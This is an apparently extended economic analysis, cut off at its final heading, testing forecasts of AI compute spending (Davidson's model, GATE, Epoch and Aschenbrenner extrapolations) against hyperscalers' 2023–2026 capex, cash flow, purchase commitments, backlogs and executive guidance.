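The FTM was also wrong about which part of training spending would grow fastest. Davidson expected total spending to rise slowly while the largest training run took a rapidly growing share of it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a best guess that, by early 2026, no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The graders stress that labs disclose little about training compute and that their own uncertainty is very wide. If they are right,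 total spending rose by more than 60 percent in a year when the largest run hardly grew.

### Level

TrendForce's figures imply that nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. GATE's $25 trillion is 54 times as much. The $465 billion is probably too low, but other measures show a similar gap.

| Spending in 2025 | Amount | GATE's default is larger by | With wedge and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
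| Four companies, AI only | about $310 billion | 81× | 52× |
| Four companies, Bloomberg's count | $359 billion | 70× | 45× |
| Nine companies, all capex | $465 billion | 54× | 34× |
| Whole world, AI only | about $500 billion | 50× | 32× |

The last row is the fairest comparison because the planner invests for the whole world and only in AI. Excluding ordinary data centers lowers the total by about as much as including other buyers raises it. Even the lowest figure Epoch has published for the planner, $11 trillion for compute supply alone, is 22 times the world's AI capex.

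The gap is much smaller in hardware than in dollars. If nearly all of the $25 trillion went to hardware, GATE's cost formula implies that the planner adds about 5.5 times its existing stock of computing power in one year. By Dean's figures, the world added the equivalent of 11 million H100 chips in 2025 to a stock of 8.5 million, or about 1.3 times that stock. Relative to existing stock, the planner therefore adds about four times as much computing power as the world did, while spending 50 times as much money. If the planner starts with the larger stock that some of *GATE*'s sources suggest, it adds only about twice as much as the world did, relative to existing stock.

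The FTM also gets the level of spending wrong, projecting too little. Goldman's figure of $494 billion for compute in 2026 is about ten times what Davidson's growth rate gives. Some of the gap comes from a difference in definition, since a server costs more than the chips in it. Without adjusting for that difference, the FTM's path wouldn't reach $494 billion until about 2037.

By the same kind of calculation, if AI spending kept growing by 68 percent a year and the world economy grew by 5 percent, AI would reach the planner's share of 24 percent of world output in about 2034. This is not a forecast. Epoch AI points out that even a further speed-up in compute production would require dramatic economic changes.

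### What other comparisons found

The best-known retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, seems to contradict the growth figures above. It concludes that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on chip prices, and that they more or less predicted the data center boom. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Davidson's numbers against Epoch's data.

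That verdict makes sense next to the essay's main subject, the error about algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200 percent. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of 2.2 and 27, so they were off by a factor of 12. Davidson's forecast of total spending was off by a factor of about 2.4, because he expected growth of 25 percent a year and the recorded rate was 68 percent. That error is minor for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, but it is large for understanding how investors behave, and for that purpose the credit for predicting the boom is too generous.

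The forecasts that extended the recent trend did better. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion for 2026 was about a third too low. He had defended it as reasonable by citing a forecast from Nvidia's competitor AMD that implied more than $700 billion of AI spending by 2027. Goldman's figure for 2026 is already higher than that.

His growth rate is harder to judge because estimates of 2024 spending differ. He put it at about $150 billion, *GATE* at $200 billion and Dean at $270 billion. Reaching $765 billion two years later requires growth of 96 percent a year from $200 billion, or 68 percent a year from $270 billion. His rate of 83 percent is between the two.

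AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in early 2026 and found that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that compute was mostly on schedule. Later data fit the compute finding. Dean had forecast that the equivalent of 18 million H100s would be available by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. One of the graders later said, in a comment quoted by the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction and that valuations were back on trend.

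Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported in June that hyperscaler capex was on track with Epoch's earlier projection. All these successful projections were for one or two years ahead, in a period when growth stayed high. None tests whether extending a trend would have predicted the start of the boom, and the figures from the decade before 2023 suggest it wouldn't have.

### Has the wake-up happened?

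In the FTM, investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, which Davidson calculates is worth about $3 trillion a year. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's tally that relies on guesswork for the smaller companies, put the whole industry's revenue at $116–140 billion a year in mid-2026, including $47 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. By Davidson's arithmetic, that corresponds to less than 0.3 percent of tasks.

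Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for it, but that value would have to be more than 20 times what they pay to total $3 trillion.

Revenue sets only a lower limit, though, because the trigger depends on AI's potential. The evidence on that potential is patchy and comes from unusual kinds of work. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics papers acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution. It also found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

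AI would pass the trigger threshold if, for example, it could readily do half the work in occupations that earn 12 percent of all pay for cognitive work. Programming and office work might well meet that condition by late 2026, but nobody seems to have measured it in Davidson's terms.

The FTM's formula gives a later date because it sets the trigger at about 2.5 million times the size of the largest training run of mid-2022. Epoch estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that effective compute has since grown 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, the largest run reaches the trigger in the second half of 2028. At the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected, it would take until about 2034. If the largest run did stop growing in 2025, even 2028 is too early.

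The surge began in 2023, so the uncertainty about 2026 matters less. Epoch AI's curve of 72 percent annual growth starts in the second quarter of 2023. Davidson, who was finishing his report at about that time, thought AI could then readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. Spending therefore surged when AI was far short of the trigger, and it grew much faster than the FTM allows even once the trigger is reached. Investors either expected much more from AI than it could yet do, or reacted to something the rule leaves out, such as fear of losing customers to a competitor.

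Aschenbrenner's account of the timing has a similar problem. He expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026, and thought this would persuade companies to invest as heavily as they could. By then the whole industry had only just passed $100 billion, yet investment was already above his projection.

Davidson also described the wake-up more loosely, as the point when powerful people grasp how much AI could be worth. Spending of 0.6 percent of world output seems too low to show that they fully accept this. They may be only partly convinced, or they may be fully convinced but limited by the supply of chips and electricity.

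### What a wrong slope and a wrong level mean

The FTM takes its starting level from data, so the record can test only its growth rate. Davidson set that rate at 25 percent, which was too low, and he listed the model's "hacky assumptions" about investment among its limitations. A rate of 68 percent would fit the record, so the error doesn't show that investors ignore rules of thumb. But such a rule could be made to fit any steady growth rate after the fact, without explaining it.

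An error in the level of spending is more serious for GATE, because its planner chooses that level. If the world spends a fiftieth of the model's optimal amount, then the model is wrong about the payoff from AI or the cost of pursuing it, or the people making the decision don't expect to receive the payoff. GATE also leaves little room for spending to grow as a share of output, because a planner who starts at 24 percent can raise that share only about fourfold before nothing is left to consume. The four companies' capital spending has already quadrupled as a share of world output since 2023, from a very small base, and the default planner has no reason to increase investment so gradually.

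A much smaller change in beliefs may be enough to close the 50-fold gap. GATE's adjustment costs are so steep that when the value of hardware drops, spending drops by a larger factor. At $25 trillion a year, the last unit of hardware costs the planner about 1,700 times its normal price. Suppose a company expects to keep a tenth of the value and gives the venture a 50 percent chance of success, with nothing if it fails. Hardware is then worth a twentieth as much to the company as to the planner, or about 84 times the normal price. At that value, the formula gives total spending of around $460 billion, very close to what the world spent in 2025.

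This calculation is crude because it assumes that almost all the money goes on hardware and that the value of a unit doesn't depend on how much others buy. Potlogea and Ho's own adjustments were milder and had a much weaker effect. Still, a forward-looking investor with ordinary doubts could have chosen a level of spending close to the actual one.

The slope is no better at separating the theories. Take four hypothetical investors who each spend $100 billion on machines in the first year. One raises spending by 68 percent every year out of habit. The others follow q theory in its proportional form,

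growth of capacity = (q − 1)/a,

where q is again the value of one more dollar's worth of capacity and *a* the steepness of adjustment costs. If demand grows as fast as capacity for a few years, q stays constant and spending grows at a constant rate.

| Investor | Value per dollar if all goes well | Chance of that | q | a | Spending over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | – | – | – | – | 100, 168, 282, 474 |
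| Modest return, easy to expand | $1.68 | 100% | 1.68 | 1 | 100, 168, 282, 474 |
| Huge return, hard to expand | $7.80 | 100% | 7.8 | 10 | 100, 168, 282, 474 |
| Huge but doubtful return, hard to expand | $15.60 | 50% | 7.8 | 10 | 100, 168, 282, 474 |

All four investors multiply their spending by 4.7 in three years, as the four companies did. An outsider with only the annual totals can work out (*q* − 1)/*a* but not *q* or *a* separately, and can't tell whether the first investor has thought about returns at all. Economists call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

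The investors would respond differently to news. If they learned that capacity will earn half as much as they had expected, the one who follows habit would still grow by 68 percent. The two who find expansion hard would slow to 29 percent, because capacity would still be worth far more than it costs. The one with the modest return would value a dollar of capacity at 84 cents and let some of it wear out. If they learned instead that the doubtful venture is certain to succeed, the last investor's growth would jump to 146 percent and the others would not change their plans.

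The annual totals show one such break, after 2023, when growth rose from about 25 percent a year to more than 60 percent. The investor who repeats last year's growth rate could not have produced that jump, but any of the four investors could have produced the growth in the years that followed.

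## Whether spending follows past spending, revenue and cash flow

Annual totals can't show whether capital spending grew by 68 percent a year out of habit or because a calculation happened to give that rate. Quarterly accounts are more useful because they also include revenue and cash flow, and most rules of thumb base capital spending on one of these or on past spending.

### Repeating the growth rate

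Epoch AI's growth rate of 72 percent a year comes from eleven quarters of data on five hyperscalers. Epoch took the logarithm of each quarter's total, because constant percentage growth then becomes a straight line, and found the line

ln(capex) = a + b × quarter

that fitted best. The slope b is about 0.136, or growth of 14.5 percent a quarter. In February 2026, Epoch extended the line and got $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The outcome, as Epoch AI later reported, was $156.1 billion.

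This is weaker evidence for 72 percent annual growth than it seems. Spending in the previous quarter was $140.6 billion, about 4 percent above the trend line, and it then grew by only 11 percent, or 52 percent at an annual rate. A forecaster who started from $140.6 billion and assumed 50 percent annual growth would have predicted $155.6 billion, which is closer to the actual figure than Epoch's forecast. Companies also order chips and start buildings many months ahead, so any smooth extrapolation should predict the next quarter well.

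Later quarters are a harder test. Their outcomes below are estimates, because Fitzgerald's totals leave out Oracle and use each company's own definition of capex. His first-quarter total was about $23 billion below Epoch's, so the second-quarter estimate is his $172 billion plus $23 billion. The third-quarter estimate is his $210 billion plus the $28.5 billion that Oracle spent from June to August.

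| Quarter | Epoch's line | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $135 billion | $140.6 billion | +4% |
| Q1 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | +1% |
| Q2 2026 | $178 billion | about $195 billion | +10% |
| Q3 2026 | $203 billion | about $239 billion | +17% |

Even if spending had grown 78 percent a year, the top of Epoch's confidence interval, it would have reached only $207 billion in the third quarter. Part of the excess comes from Amazon's jump in spending outside its cloud business, but Microsoft's new treatment of leases makes the excess look smaller than it is.

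The rule does much worse over a longer period. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals from 2020, which are close to those for the four largest companies. The second column below shows what each year's spending would have been if the previous year's growth rate had continued.

| Year | Rule's forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $177 billion | $159 billion | +11% |
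| 2023 | $193 billion | $154 billion | +25% |
| 2024 | $149 billion | $241 billion | −38% |
| 2025 | $377 billion | $416 billion | −9% |
| 2026 | $718 billion | $777 billion (expected) | −8% |

Spending fell slightly in 2023 and then rose by more than half, and the rule predicted neither change. Epoch's fit avoids this problem because it starts in the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release. That starting point is sensible, but Epoch chose it after seeing how spending grew.

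Still, the extrapolation did better than professional forecasts. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast that the five companies would spend about $602 billion in 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025. Goldman Sachs reported an analysts' consensus of $527 billion, up from $465 billion a few weeks earlier. Epoch's extrapolation gave $770 billion, which is much closer to what the companies now expect. The analysts expected growth to slow, as it usually does when a number gets very large, but it sped up.

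### A fixed share of revenue

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of accounts from 510 large American companies and found that the median ratio of capex to revenue was 4 percent. The hyperscalers' ratios are far higher and have risen sharply in a single year.

| Capex as a share of revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 39% |
| Alphabet | 23% | 40% |
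| Meta | 38% | 54% |
| Oracle (June–August) | 57% | 147% |

The Alphabet ratios are Rijo's. The others come from dividing reported capex by reported revenue, with the Oracle figures taken from 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Fitzgerald's yearly review, puts 2025 capex at 39 percent of revenue for Microsoft and 44 percent for Meta. The Meta figure looks too high. Meta's revenue was about $51 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its capex of $72.2 billion is roughly 35 percent of four times that.

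Amazon's ratio is low partly because its retail business brings in a lot of revenue and needs relatively little capex. The ratio at AWS, its cloud business, fell gradually from 2015 to 2023, then rose sharply to more than 75 percent in 2025.

Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* found that the five companies' combined capex has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since early 2021, so a fixed share of revenue describes their spending poorly. If Alphabet had kept spending 23 percent of its revenue, its capex in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $30 billion instead of $51 billion.

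At AWS, capex rose before sales growth picked up, the reverse of the order in the accelerator model, where investment follows growth in sales. Capex doubled in 2024 and rose another 81 percent in 2025, but sales growth didn't reach 39 percent until the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon said it was the fastest in nearly five years. The company also says it doesn't have enough capacity to meet demand, so its cloud sales depend on how much it has already built. A correlation between revenue and capex at AWS could easily come from capex driving revenue.

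### A fixed share of cash flow

Operating cash flow is a more natural basis for a budget than revenue, because it is the cash left after a company pays its wages and suppliers. Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow with their cash capex, leaving out new finance leases because signing one takes little cash. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow grew by about 23 percent a year and capex by about 70 percent.

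Capex grew by a factor of 1.70 each year and cash flow by 1.23, so the share of cash flow spent on capex rose by a factor of 1.38 each year. Epoch's trend lines for the two meet around the third quarter of 2026, when the share would reach 100%. Dividing by 1.38 for each year before then gives the earlier shares on trend.

| Third quarter of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex as a share of operating cash flow, on trend | 38% | 52% | 72% | 100% |

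In Platformonomics' figures for the four largest companies, capex was also 72 percent of operating cash flow in 2025 ($416 billion out of $580 billion). The date when capex meets operating cash flow is less certain than the table suggests. It ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026 depending on where the cash flow trend starts, and seasonal adjustment delays it by about a quarter.

If the four companies had kept to the 2023 share, their capex would have grown by 23 percent a year, from $155 billion in 2023 to about $290 billion in 2026. That is well under half of what they now expect to spend that year.

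The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell 70 percent, from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Most of the drop came in the latest quarter, when the twelve-month figure fell by $88 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter.

Epoch's trends projected that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's followed in the third quarter, at minus $2.1 billion, its first negative quarter since the company went public in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026).

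Some of this came from fines and legal settlements rather than investment. Alphabet paid a European Commission fine during the quarter, and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta had billions of dollars in legal settlements.

A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Companies deduct the cost of a server from profit over several years, so Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation while paying $51.4 billion for new equipment.

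### Does a shortage of cash slow them down?

In 1988, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen treated a close link between cash flow and investment as a sign that a company has trouble raising outside money. In 1997, Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales re-examined the low-dividend companies in that study and found that investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies that seemed to have the easiest access to money. The strength of the link is therefore a poor guide to whether a lack of cash is limiting a company's investment.

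The hyperscalers' cash flow and capex have both risen for three years, so the two will be strongly correlated whatever the cause. Comparing companies with different amounts of spare cash is more informative. If a shortage of cash slowed spending, the companies with the least left over in 2025 should have raised capex the least in 2026.

| | Capex as a share of operating cash flow, 2025 | Latest share | Capex growth, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 |
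|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 104% (June–August) | 123% | 235% |
| Amazon | 97% | 125% (twelve months) | 118% |
| Microsoft | 74% | below 100% | 29% |
| Meta | 62% | 106% | 80% |
| Alphabet | 56% | 121% | 114% |

Oracle and Amazon had the least cash to spare and raised spending the most. Microsoft still had cash left over and raised spending the least. Adding back the leases it no longer counts would bring its spending growth to about 50 percent, which is still the lowest. Alphabet doesn't fit this pattern, and five companies are too few to establish one, but there is no sign that the companies short of cash held back.

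Oracle's capex and free cash flow imply that its operations brought in about $23 billion from June to August, more than its revenue of $19.35 billion. Presumably some customers paid in advance. If so, that cash came from the same future business that the data centers are for, and spending in line with cash flow is hardly backward-looking.

Alphabet's third quarter is the clearest case of capex and cash moving in opposite directions. Operating cash flow fell by 13 percent from a year earlier while capex more than doubled. The fall came mostly from inventory, taxes, unpaid customer bills and similar items, which absorbed $17.4 billion. Without such items in either year, cash flow would have risen by about a third, but capex would still have gone from 54 to 86 percent of it. To cover the gap, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back none of its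 own stock. It would have had no reason to take these steps if it had budgeted a fixed share of its cash for capex.

### Matching rivals

A company might instead watch its competitors and raise spending when they do. The growth rates in Platformonomics' review look a little like that.

| Capex growth | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45% | 83% | 56% |
| Alphabet | about flat | 63% | 74% |
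| Meta | fell | 40% | 84% |
| AWS | fell | about doubled | 81% |

Microsoft raised its spending first, and the others did so a year later. The table could look the same if the companies had ignored one another and reacted to the same news. Microsoft saw that news early through its partnership with OpenAI. ChatGPT alarmed Alphabet almost at once, and Fitzgerald attributes Alphabet's late start to the time it takes to get large amounts of new equipment running.

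A change that affects only one company helps to separate these explanations. In late 2024, while renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI, Microsoft slowed its construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data center capacity and told investors that its capex growth would slow. The other three still spent much more in 2025. The pause may even have increased their spending, since the new OpenAI agreement was no longer exclusive and other cloud companies could compete for the work. Microsoft reversed its guidance a quarter later, perhaps to match its rivals or perhaps just because demand was strong.

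Meta is the company most likely to be following its rivals' spending. It has no large cloud business to help pay for its machines, yet Mark Zuckerberg has said it will have "industry-leading levels of compute", a target that depends on how much other companies buy.

Apple is the obvious exception. It competes with several of these companies and is one of the richest in the world, but it isn't in any of the usual counts of hyperscaler capex. Yu and colleagues found that the tech sector's huge capital spending comes from fewer than half a dozen firms. They also scored companies on how deeply AI is built into their business, and since 2023 Apple has been the only one of the seven giant American technology stocks without the top score. The pressure to keep up seems to affect only companies that already expect AI to be central to their business, which makes it hard to separate that pressure from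 an expectation of returns.

### Cash as a ceiling

Cash may matter more from now on, because companies previously had more than they needed for capital spending. In 2023 the hyperscalers spent 38 percent of their cash flow on capex, so they could more than double it without outside funding. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that large American companies in general also had spare cash. Their cash reached 3.3 times their capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, and they have been drawing down that cash since, partly to pay for AI.

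The next table extends both of Epoch's trends, starting from the four companies' cash flow in 2025 and their forecast capex for 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, growing 23% a year | $710 billion | $880 billion | $1,080 billion |
| Capex, growing 70% a year | $730 billion | $1,240 billion | $2,110 billion |
| Money to raise elsewhere | $20 billion | $360 billion | $1,030 billion |

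Lenders and shareholders could probably supply the $360 billion, though perhaps not a trillion dollars the year after. If they let capex rise to any fixed multiple of cash flow, it can grow faster than cash flow only until it reaches that multiple, and afterward it grows at the same rate. If cash flow grows 23 percent a year, capex growth would then be very close to the rate in Davidson's model, though for a different reason.

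Kopcke and Brauman report that internal cash flow has historically covered at least 85 percent of American businesses' capital budgets, which suggests a limit on capital spending of roughly 118 percent of cash flow. On the trend above, the four companies would pass that limit in 2027. But the figure is an average across all businesses, so individual companies can exceed it, as Oracle and Amazon already have.

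The calculation also assumes that AI spending doesn't raise the growth of cash flow. Epoch states the same assumption. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29 percent in the year to September 2026, a little above the trend. If new data centers earn enough, the ceiling will rise along with spending.

There are some signs that outside money is becoming more expensive. Amazon's shares fell by 7 percent after its October results, and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that investors were worried about how fast the company was using up cash. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, described a similar reaction to Meta results that had at first looked strong. A lower share price makes it more expensive to fund data centers by selling stock. Microsoft told investors in July that it expected to keep its free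 cash flow positive through June 2027. If it treats that as a limit rather than a forecast, it has already adopted a cash-based ceiling on spending.

So far, though, the companies have not slowed their spending after their free cash flow turned negative. The four largest spenders' capex grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, when three of them had negative free cash flow, than in the second.

Analysts expect spending to level off soon. At a conference in September, one analyst predicted that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate (Saxena 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The consensus in Vanguard's chart is higher but flattens abruptly, at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. That annual level is roughly what the cash flow trend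 could support by 2028. Analysts also expected spending to slow in 2026.

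## What guidance and long-term contracts show about planning

A company may decide to buy a server a year or two before the purchase appears in capex, so contracts for later years are better evidence of what it expects now. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (contracts to buy goods or services later) at the end of September 2026, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than four times the capex it forecasts for the year.

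Alphabet's purchase commitments cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some of the hardware is stock for sale to customers, so a good part of the money may never become capex. The growth of the total is more informative than its size. It rose from a little over $300 billion at the end of March to $811 billion at the end of June, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026). Commitments thus grew about 2.5-fold, while capex rose by 26 percent between the first and second quarters. Of the June total, $201 billion was due within a year and about $610 billion later.

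None of the rules of thumb would produce such a jump, because Alphabet's revenue, cash flow and past spending had changed far less in three months.

### Firm promises and loose ones

The other large spenders have also made long-term commitments, but they disclose different details, and some commitments are easier to get out of than others.

| Company | Promise | Amount | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
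| Alphabet, September 2026 | Purchases | $924 billion | Signed |
| Alphabet, September 2026 | Leases not yet begun | $130.5 billion | Signed |
| Alphabet, September 2026 | Guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment | $98.5 billion | Due only if others fail to pay |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Leases not yet begun | $329 billion | Some still conditional |
| Oracle, November 2025 | Leases not yet begun | $248 billion | Signed |

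(On its October earnings call, Alphabet gave $152 billion for leases, which includes some other obligations.)

Microsoft's total for leases that had not yet begun was $92.7 billion a year earlier. The leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last from one to 20 years. BTW Media points out that the difference between the two totals isn't the amount Microsoft signed during the year, because some leases began and were no longer counted. The total also doesn't show how much of the space will have power, or when.

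Meta's deal in Louisiana is much closer to an option. Under the terms it announced in October 2025, Meta initially leases the data center for four years and can then choose whether to extend. If it leaves, it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the site's value. Amazon has said more about its customers' purchase commitments than about its own, though it plans to double its power capacity by the end of 2027.

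The AI labs' deals range from contracts with minimum payments to statements of intent. According to VectorShift, OpenAI agreed in autumn 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. OpenAI has also promised Amazon more than $100 billion, and its 2025 agreement with Oracle was for about $300 billion. The three deals total at least $650 billion, or 13 times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

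In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. But some of the deals announced that autumn were not binding. For example, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic's contracts differ in the same way. Its $44.9 billion deal with Microsoft sets a minimum, while the $15 billion a year for xAI's data centers is a maximum. Anthropic has also committed to use 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips and has made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026).

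Even a firm contract with a lab depends on the lab's ability to pay, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic yet earns enough to cover commitments this large.

### Are they following orders?

Executives at all the cloud companies say they are building for customers who are already waiting. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch" and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of what AWS would build that year. A few months earlier, CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported, he had told analysts that Amazon was investing aggressively "because we see the demand".

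If the companies invest only in response to orders, they are closer to accelerator investors than their contracts suggest. Orders come one step before sales, but the companies still wait for customers to commit before they invest.

Companies' order backlogs fit this account quite well. A backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned.

| Backlog | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
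|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $392 billion | $677 billion |
| AWS | $200 billion | $578 billion |
| Alphabet | $155 billion (cloud only) | $568 billion |
| Total | $747 billion | $1,823 billion |

The total grew about 2.4-fold in a year, faster than capex at any of the three companies. The AWS backlog rose by $82 billion between June (Chen 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*) and September (鲍), which was more than AWS's capex for the quarter.

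Capacity also sells as soon as it exists. Jassy said in October that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as quickly. When Microsoft's engineers got more work out of its existing machines, Azure sold the extra at once. By autumn, customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*. (A machine-made summary of Amazon's July call, Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), stretches this to most of 2028, but Jassy's own words about 2028 were only that the demand Amazon already had was "striking", as quoted by Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.)

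So the claim that demand exceeds supply is believable. It doesn't settle whether the companies are looking ahead, for several reasons.

Customer orders cover much shorter periods than the leases and assets used to fill them. Microsoft's backlog has an average duration of 2.3 years, and about 30 percent of it will become revenue within 12 months, while some of its leases last 20 years. Amazon expects chips and servers to last five or six years and data centers more than 30. A company that signs a 20-year lease to serve an order for two or three years is counting on renewals or new customers for most of the lease. In the year to June, Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun grew about 3.5-fold, while its backlog grew by 84 percent.

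Many of the orders depend on forecasts of the buyer's own revenue. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, but it is betting on revenue it doesn't have. Such contracts shift the forecasting from the cloud company to the lab, but the cloud company is still exposed, because it will be left with the machines if the lab can't pay.

OpenAI accounted for at least about $218 billion, almost a third, of the $678 billion backlog Microsoft reported in July. The total had grown 84 percent in a year, from about $368 billion. Without OpenAI it grew 25 percent, so other customers' share could be at most 1.25 × 368, or $460 billion. Microsoft had put OpenAI's share at about 45 percent in January. An analyst on the October call said that OpenAI provided 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, which would make its share of the backlog much larger than its share of current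 sales. However, all of the backlog's growth between March and June came from customers other than frontier labs.

Shortages also make demand look larger than it is, because buyers who expect to be turned away have good reason to ask for more than they need and to ask several suppliers. Jassy wrote that two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its own general-purpose chip.

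Not every company has customer orders to guide its spending. Meta builds mostly for its own use. In October it told investors that its Muse models were expensive to run, but that it expected to make them more than ten times cheaper within a year, so they would be profitable once the revenue arrived. This is purely a forecast of future returns. In the summer, according to Fitzgerald, Meta had said its plans were geared towards "maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity".

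Microsoft doesn't take every order it could. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the company might sell large customers more capacity at the right price, but would otherwise wait and build a broader customer base. In an accelerator model, an investor has no reason to prefer some buyers over others.

### Promising early and buying late

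In July, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, was asked how the company would protect itself if the industry overbuilt. She said most of the spending was on processors with fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow those purchases if demand changed. Land and buildings were a smaller share of the cost, and the company could delay much of the construction or fill the buildings in stages. Nadella added that "all of us" were reading about 1873, when a financial panic followed a railroad boom.

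This is how one would expect a forward-looking investor to act under uncertainty. Power and buildings take longest to obtain, so Microsoft secures them early. Chips are the most expensive part and lose value fastest, so it waits as long as it can to buy them. The building works like an option on the chips, because it lets Microsoft expand later without having to decide now.

Alphabet seems less able to wait, since its commitments include chips as well as buildings. But its filing doesn't split the $924 billion by type, so Alphabet may be able to delay or resell a large part of it.

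Hood's account is also weakened by how much longer shortages have lasted than she expected. In January 2025 she thought Microsoft's AI capacity would roughly match near-term demand by June. In July she expected shortages to last at least until December, and in October at least until the following June. Directions on Microsoft (2025) quoted her as admitting that October, "We know we’re behind. We do need to spend." In October 2026 demand still exceeded supply. Her errors all went in the same direction, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single error.

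### Forty percent a year

The most explicit forecast of returns came from Jassy in October 2026. *Andy Jassy’s prediction* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. AWS's annual revenue was then running at $184 billion. Reaching $1 trillion would require yearly growth of 40 percent for five years or 18 percent for ten.

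AWS's signed orders can't cover the forecast growth of 40 percent a year. If AWS has sales of about $180 billion in 2026, that growth means about $250 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2028, or $600 billion together. The whole backlog of signed orders is $578 billion, and some of it must be for later years. The forecast isn't necessarily rash, because many customers pay as they go and never appear in the backlog, but Amazon has to predict how much those customers will buy.

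Most of what companies run on AWS does not yet use AI much, but Jassy expects that work to become the largest source of AI demand. The main uncertainty is whether this demand will grow as steeply as the labs' demand has, and Jassy told analysts in July that he didn't know, as Tunguz noted. He said in October that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was available now. In q theory terms, he accepts high adjustment costs because he thinks early capacity is worth more.

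Executives have an interest in giving reasons like these, because shareholders would be unlikely to accept habit as a reason for raising the budget. The accuracy of the executives' forecasts is more useful evidence.

### Forecasts and outcomes

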